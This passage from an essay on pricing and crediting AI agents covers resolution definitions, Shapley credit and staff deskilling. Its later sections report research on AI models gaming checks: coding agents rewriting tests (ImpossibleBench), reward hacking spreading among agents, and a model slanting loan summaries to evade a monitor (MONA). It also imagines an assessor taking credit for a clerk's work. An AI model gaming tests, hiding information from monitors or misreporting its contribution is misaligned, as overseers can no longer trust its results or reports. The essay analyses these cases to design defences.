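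Under the change, the buyer pays the same amount for the agent's preparation whether or not it saves staff time. The handoff in Durr's example saved 13 minutes. Suppose 40 of 100 handoffs save that much, and in the other 60 the agent collects the wrong details and the employee loses two minutes starting again. The staff save 520 minutes and lose 120, so the average handoff saves 4 minutes instead of 13. The buyer still pays $99. If only 10 of the 100 handoffs saved 13 minutes and the rest went wrong, the staff would lose 50 minutes overall and the buyer would still pay $99.

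More is at stake in sales conversations, since Intercom's *Fin pricing* sets a charge of $9.99 for each "qualification". The buyer pays when Fin matches a potential customer to the buyer's criteria and books a sales call, or when it sends them to sign up on their own. HubSpot counts a lead as a resolution even if the agent finds that the person is not worth pursuing. That finding may well save a salesperson time, but if it is wrong, the buyer loses a sale and nobody will notice.

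The effects of an error can appear later and in a different part of the company. If a support agent wrongly tells a customer that the company will refund a delivery charge, the customer leaves the chat satisfied, and the finance department receives the complaint three weeks later. At the insurer, an AI rewarded for every proposal the reviewer accepts could propose slightly generous settlements. Customers would not complain, and a hurried reviewer might approve the settlements, so the loss would appear only in the annual accounts.

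To catch this, the buyer has to measure the joint outcome and the cost of the later stages. It can randomly assign some handoffs to be prepared by the AI and others to be handled by staff from the beginning, then compare total staff time and the number of corrections. It can also charge the vendor for the cost of errors that the finance department traces to the AI. This second remedy is weak in the same way as all attribution in single cases, because the buyer may be able to tell from a chat log that the AI gave the wrong answer, but not whether an employee would have given the right one.

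### Changing the definition

The vendor can also change what it counts as a success without changing the conversations. Under the May version of HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (2026), any handoff to a person within 72 hours prevented a charge. Under the August version, only a handoff that the customer triggers does. The charge now stands when a manager assigns the conversation to an employee and, as the rule is worded, when the agent passes on a question because its confidence is low. HubSpot may have been spelling out a rule it already applied, and according to its announcement, it had cut its price in April from $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. But a buyer who compared June's resolution rate with September's could mistake the change of wording for a better agent.

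Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) states that from 18 May the company's automated resolution rate would include contained conversations as well as verified ones. If 400 of 1,000 conversations end as verified and 200 as contained, the reported rate rises from 40% to 60% although the AI has done nothing differently. Zendesk warned buyers that the figure might increase. It is also recalculating up to two years of past results, so the trend on the dashboard will be consistent but will no longer match reports that managers saved earlier. Zendesk still bills only for verified conversations, but a manager whose bonus depends on the rate, or a vendor quoting it to new buyers, benefits from the higher number.

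Published rates are therefore weak evidence of which product is better. Jovanović examined the public pages of twelve vendors in September 2026 and found that ten advertised a resolution rate, from 60% to 98%, but only three defined a resolution. None of the ten gave the number of conversations behind its percentage.

Buyers can address this by agreeing on the definition of success before signing. Mansfield, a consultant who advises companies on negotiating with Salesforce, recommends writing it into the order form, along with examples, a dispute procedure and a way to verify the bill. If the vendor later wants a new definition, the buyer can ask it to score the same month's conversations under both definitions. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the wording, and any remaining change in the score is the effect of the AI.

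### AI agents that exploit the check

An AI agent itself can also learn to pass a check without doing the work. Malenfant's agents did this when rewritten instructions taught them to rely on a pattern in the game instead of looking up the danger.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents cheat on tests, the short programs that check whether code gives the expected results. The researchers altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, they changed an expected answer by one. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass meant that the agent had taken a shortcut, such as rewriting the test or adding a special case for the altered answer. OpenAI's GPT-5, an August 2025 model that newer ones have since surpassed, passed 76% of the altered tasks based on real software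 repairs. Cheating fell almost to zero when the researchers hid the tests from the agents.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

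A shortcut might also spread between agents, but only if they share notes, past conversations or a common memory. A support agent usually handles one customer's conversation and doesn't see how other copies behave.

An insurer could accidentally spread shortcuts among its AI assessors by letting them consult recently settled claims for guidance, because a careless proposal that a reviewer approved becomes an example of accepted work. If an auditor later finds the mistake, the insurer should remove the assessors' access to the file, because a file that is only marked as wrong still contains the shortcut. Bad settlements that agents copied from one another would also cluster, so the auditor should sample across agents and weeks.

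Unlike a coding agent, which can open the file that contains its tests, a support agent cannot edit the vendor's billing rules. But it does write half of the conversation that Zendesk's language model reads before approving the charge. An agent that confidently announces success might pass more often than one that admits uncertainty, even when their answers are equally good. If a vendor tries several versions of its agent and keeps the one with the most verified resolutions, it will tend to keep the wording that passes the check most often, even if nobody planned it.

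Vendors have reason to choose versions that way, because the resolution rate sets their income and features in their advertising. Salesforce's announcement of the purchase promotes Fin's own model, Apex, for its "industry-leading resolution rates". A buyer can protect itself by judging the agent on evidence that the agent does not write and the vendor did not use to select the agent, such as whether the refund reached the customer's account.

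## Gaming the comparison the AI is measured against

A buyer who judges an AI on evidence the AI cannot write protects only one side of the comparison. The AI's contribution is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome under the alternative, so it also grows when the alternative gets worse, as in Heydari's arithmetic example of people losing their skill.

### Staff who get out of practice

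Suppose the insurer's clerk and reviewer have worked with the AI for two years. Without it, they would now settle 70 claims in 100 correctly instead of 80. With it, the workflow still reaches 90, and the other numbers in the insurer's table stay the same.

| Per 100 claims | Staff in practice | Staff out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the AI | 90 | 90 |
| Correct without the AI | 80 | 70 |
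| Effect in an A/B test | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value of the AI | 16.7 | 20 |
| Shapley value of the clerk | 14.2 | 12.5 |
| Shapley value of the reviewer | 19.2 | 17.5 |

If the insurer pays the vendor $100 for each correct settlement in the removal effect, the bill per 100 claims doubles to $2,000 for the same 90 settlements. The Shapley value rises less because the removal effect makes up only a third of it.

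Yang and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded by Shapley value cannot gain by sabotaging others, because sabotage shrinks the total to be divided. But in the insurer's case the total is still 50, because the damage appears only when the AI is absent. Even if the full workflow's result also fell from 90 to 88, the AI's share would be 19.3, above the original 16.7.

An AI that teaches staff scores worse under the same arithmetic. If its explanations raised the staff's score to 88 without it and 93 with it, the insurer would settle three more claims correctly, but the measured effect would fall from 10 to 5.

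### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced software for spotting growths. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date. The study compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations with it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

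| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

An analyst with only the last two rows would credit the AI with a 2.9-point gain, though a gap of that size could be chance. The examinations with AI did 3.1 points worse than those in the first row, which could also be chance. The 6-point fall in unaided detection is harder to dismiss as chance (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such software may have reported larger gains partly because the control arm had got worse.

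They also give many reasons for caution. The patients in the second period were younger and more often men, although the fall in detection rates remained after adjustment for age and sex. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back.

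According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), critics also objected that neither total adenomas nor advanced adenomas per examination fell significantly. The objection about total adenomas is weak, since they fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, a drop that narrowly missed significance. The objection about advanced adenomas is stronger, because they stayed at 0.06 per examination and are the ones doctors most want to find.

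### Evidence against lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
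|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. This is limited reassurance, because some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and that phase fell an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval in the Polish study was 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are consistent with a modest loss. A three-year study by Okumura and others, discussed in an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found no decline without AI. Pedersen and colleagues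 warn that ordinary learning could have hidden a loss in a study that long, too.

They suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the AI entirely, which would reconcile the results. The Polish doctors still used the AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. An A/B test at the insurer resembles the Polish arrangement, because people work without the AI on some claims and with it on the rest. If the explanation is right, the test overstates what the insurer would lose by cancelling the contract for good.

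Random assignment can establish the short-term effect more firmly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 585 people solve fraction problems, gave about half of them GPT-5 in a sidebar for 11 of the problems, and then took it away. On the last three problems, the group that had used GPT-5 got 71% right and the others 77%. The session lasted about 15 minutes, so the result shows that AI help can lower accuracy on the next few problems, but it is weak evidence about skills built over years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) draws the same distinction and cites an experiment that found no later loss.

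### Drift and gaming

A fall in staff's unaided performance is not evidence of bad faith, because it can happen without anyone intending it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays for practice and also bears the full cost of every error its people miss. In the simulations, an organisation with a weak automatic checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a strong checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The better the checker, the less an hour of practice adds while the checker works, so the organisation sensibly pays for less practice.

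The comparison is gamed only if someone who gains from a fall in unaided performance acts to cause it. A vendor paid according to the removal effect could show reviewers a finished answer instead of the evidence, or advise the insurer to cut its training budget. Among the people with AI in Liu and colleagues' experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may already have been more motivated.

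A vendor could game the comparison without planning to. If it tries ten designs and keeps the one with the largest effect in an A/B test, it may pick the design that weakens reviewers most. This is an inference from the incentive, not a documented practice. The insurer overpays whether the cause is gaming or drift, but drift needs a different remedy because removing the incentive stops only the gaming.

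### Counting the AI more than once

Under the Shapley value, the vendor can also change the comparison by changing the list of players, even though the work stays the same. It could install two copies of its assessor and present them as separate stages, although either one does the whole job. Or it could divide the assessor into a document reader and a calculator, neither of which is useful alone.

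| How the AI appears | Clerk | AI in total | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 14.2 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Two interchangeable copies | 15 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Two indispensable halves | 13.3 | 15 | 21.7 |

With two copies, the AI's credit depends on the one that joins first, since the other adds nothing. That copy is more likely than a single AI to join before the reviewer, and the AI adds most when it joins early. Three copies would get 19 in total, and any number would get less than 20, which is what the AI adds on its own. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers a player's total under the Shapley value in submodular games, in which a player adds less as more others are present. The insurer's workflow is not submodular, because the clerk and the AI complement each other, but the AI overlaps with the reviewer enough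 for copying to raise the AI's credit.

Splitting the AI step in two has the opposite effect. The AI now contributes only once both halves have joined, so it tends to arrive late, when it adds least. In the insurer's table, the two halves together take two-thirds of each interaction between the AI and one other stage, instead of half, but those interactions are +10 and −10 and cancel. The halves also take half of the three-way interaction of −10, instead of a third, which lowers the AI's total credit from 16.7 to 15.

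An AI that mainly complements the other stages can gain credit by splitting into several parts. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives a simple example. A and B produce something only together, so each gets half the credit. If A splits into two parts that are both needed, each of the three players gets a third, and A's total share rises to two-thirds. The paper proves that no rule can both apply the Shapley value exactly to the identities people report and stop them from gaining by reporting several.

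The insurer can avoid the problem by treating everything that one vendor controls as a single player. But it then gives up neutrality about who the players are. It also has to know who owns what, which is hard when vendors resell one another's models. The grouping affects the shares, as it did for the two radiologists in the German screening study, so the contract should specify the grouping.

The Banzhaf value, which is the same as a stage's main effect in a factorial experiment, removes the vendor's gain in a different way. The AI gets 17.5 as one stage, two copies or two halves, and would get only 13.1 as three copies. But the insurer's three Banzhaf values add up to more than the 50 claims it has to divide. If it scales them down to 50, copying benefits the vendor again by raising the AI's share from 16.7 to 17.5. Even without scaling, copying cuts the reviewer's value from 20 to 16.3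 although the vendor gains nothing, so staff could still lose part of a bonus because of how a vendor packages its software.

### An AI that writes the record

Some methods, including the Semantic Shapley Value, divide credit by having a language model read the transcript of a single run. The AI being measured writes much of that transcript. The language model classifies each statement as new, repeated from an earlier message or inferred from earlier ones, and an agent's wording can influence that classification.

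The earlier claim needed the clerk's corrected date and a policy limit from either the AI or the reviewer, so the clerk should get two-thirds of the credit and the AI and the reviewer a sixth each. Now suppose the AI's report presents the corrected date as its own finding and the judge believes it. The AI alone then appears to have supplied everything the settlement needed, and so do the clerk and the reviewer together. The AI's share rises to two-thirds, and the clerk's falls to a sixth.

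The settlement is identical, so the insurer would notice nothing by watching results. On a related point, Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that the rules they study can give a creator all of the credit for choosing one method and none for choosing another, even when every method gives an equally valuable result.

Jiang and colleagues describe a test that could expose the false claim. It removes the earlier statement from what the agent saw and checks whether the agent becomes much less likely to produce the later one. The insurer could apply it by deleting the clerk's correction from the file and running the assessor again. But this requires reruns, which reading a single transcript was supposed to avoid.

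Experiments show that a model can learn to slant a record in ways a monitor misses. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, so the model could decide much more accurately if its rewrite still conveyed the nationality.

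With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than anyone could without knowing the applicant's nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on where the applicant came from. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. In a further test, a separate, fixed model made the decisions, and the summary-writer learned to influence those decisions through the tone of its summaries.

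These experiments rewarded loan decisions rather than shares of credit, but an insurer's AI that summarises the file before a reviewer or a judge reads it has the same opportunity.

### Defences and their costs

The insurer can fix the comparison in advance by measuring how staff perform without the AI before the rollout and writing that number into the contract. If they score 80, the vendor isn't paid more if they later slip to 70. But the number can become outdated. In a year of harder claims, the staff might manage only 70 alone and 80 with the AI, and the contract would pay nothing even though the AI still adds 10. Adjusting for the mix of claims helps only with the kinds of difficulty that the insurer records. A fixed number is also the wrong guide to whether to cancel the contract, because the insurer would then have to rely on its staff as they perform now.

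A holdout shows how well staff currently perform without the AI, but it adds twice as many wrong settlements once they have slipped from 80 to 70. It may not keep people in practice either. In the Polish centres, the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations after its introduction, and unaided detection was still lower than before. Holdouts also burden staff. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went four days without language models, reports that the interruption exposed gaps in their working practices. METR's developers refused tasks to avoid shorter periods without AI.

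Regular tests of unaided staff put fewer customers at risk, because they can use files that the insurer has already settled. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors among sound files and scoring both kinds of mistake, since a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise look perfect. The score is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound files wrongly flagged)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound files score 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

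The tests have to be large, because with 100 faulty files and 100 sound ones, the margin of error on that score is equivalent to catching anywhere from 31% to 69% of errors. Using 400 sound files narrows the range to between 38% and 62%, but at ten minutes a file the test then takes reviewers more than 80 hours. Reviewers may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

A test only measures the decline in skill, so the insurer also needs a rule about practice. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in 90 days. In Gan and Gan's model, requiring that people can always catch half of the errors on their own adds nothing to the organisation's costs when the checker is weak or moderate, but adds about 15% when it is strong. A promise to retrain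 people once the AI fails cannot replace practice, because if skill fades by 10% a month and training takes four months to work, staff need 37% more skill than the minimum on the day of the failure.

The payer should also run any holdout itself. A vendor that chooses the cases or the week can pick a time when the staff perform worst, such as the first days after a long spell with the AI. Even a fairly drawn holdout compares the AI with the staff as they are now, after working with it. To keep the original comparison, the insurer would need a standing group of reviewers who never use the AI, with at least ten members by the earlier calculation for randomised reviewers. That group would decide more claims wrongly for as long as it existed, and new recruits might not want to join it.

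### Rewarding only permitted paths

AI safety researchers have studied a general version of this problem, in which an agent raises its reward by changing something its designers wanted left alone. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a thing a delicate state, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action. Their examples include people's political beliefs, and a reviewer's unaided skill would also fit.

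One proposal is to reward an agent only for the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate state. For each action, the designers calculate the outcome as if the delicate state had developed as it would under some default action. In mediation terms, the delicate state is the mediator, and the agent is rewarded for the direct effect, which is calculated from Y(1, M(0)).

One of their examples is a small simulated world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident,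 it takes the short route.

For the insurer, the default would be the performance of staff who had never used the AI. The AI would be credited with the difference between 90 and 80 even after unaided performance had dropped to 70. The drawback is that the AI would also get no credit for useful effects on people, such as teaching reviewers to avoid mistakes, as Penda's tool seems to have done for its clinical officers.

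Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments cannot identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions when effects last more than one step. Designers have to simulate the default or assume how the delicate state would have changed. An insurer can record its reviewers' skill on the day the AI arrives, but cannot observe what that skill would have been two years later without the AI.

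Removing the incentive does not prevent drift either. In a simulation of an article recommender, the path-specific objective slowed the change in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Tastes still changed because users grew fonder of whatever they saw, and even random recommendations shifted them a little. The method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that it stays sound unless someone tries to change it. If the Polish result is right, unaided skill is not stable in this sense.

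### Rewarding approval instead of results

The loan experiment came from a paper proposing a different remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent's early steps for the reward that follows, including steps that raise it by corrupting a later measurement. MONA rewards each step by itself. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, the reward includes an overseer's approval, based on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this approval before seeing the outcome.

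On the loan applications, a model trained with MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference. In a programming task, the model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its code failed independent tests. Training with MONA produced better code despite a lower measured score.

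An insurer could train its assessor on an auditor's opinion of each assessment, formed before anyone settles the claim and without comparing the result with what the staff would have done. The assessor's training score would then not rise if reviewers later got worse. The auditor must not score assessments by whether reviewers later accept them, because this could teach the assessor to influence reviewers. The summary-writer learned to steer the separate decision-maker when the researchers trained it on the results of that model's decisions instead of the overseer's opinion.

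MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. They propose MONA for future systems whose plans people cannot check, and do not recommend it for current ones. MONA also depends on a good overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits a simulated world in which an agent can block the camera that measures its work. Agents blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and never under MONA with a perfect overseer. With an overseer that had learned what to approve, agents still never cheated in small pilot runs, but they did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer.

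MONA does not stop an agent from winning approval with a single persuasive step, such as a confident summary in which it takes credit for the clerk's correction. The overseer therefore still needs the original documents. Neither proposal changes what the vendor earns. A vendor that trains its assessor with MONA but collects a fee based on the removal effect can still choose whichever well-behaved version makes the staff most dependent on it.
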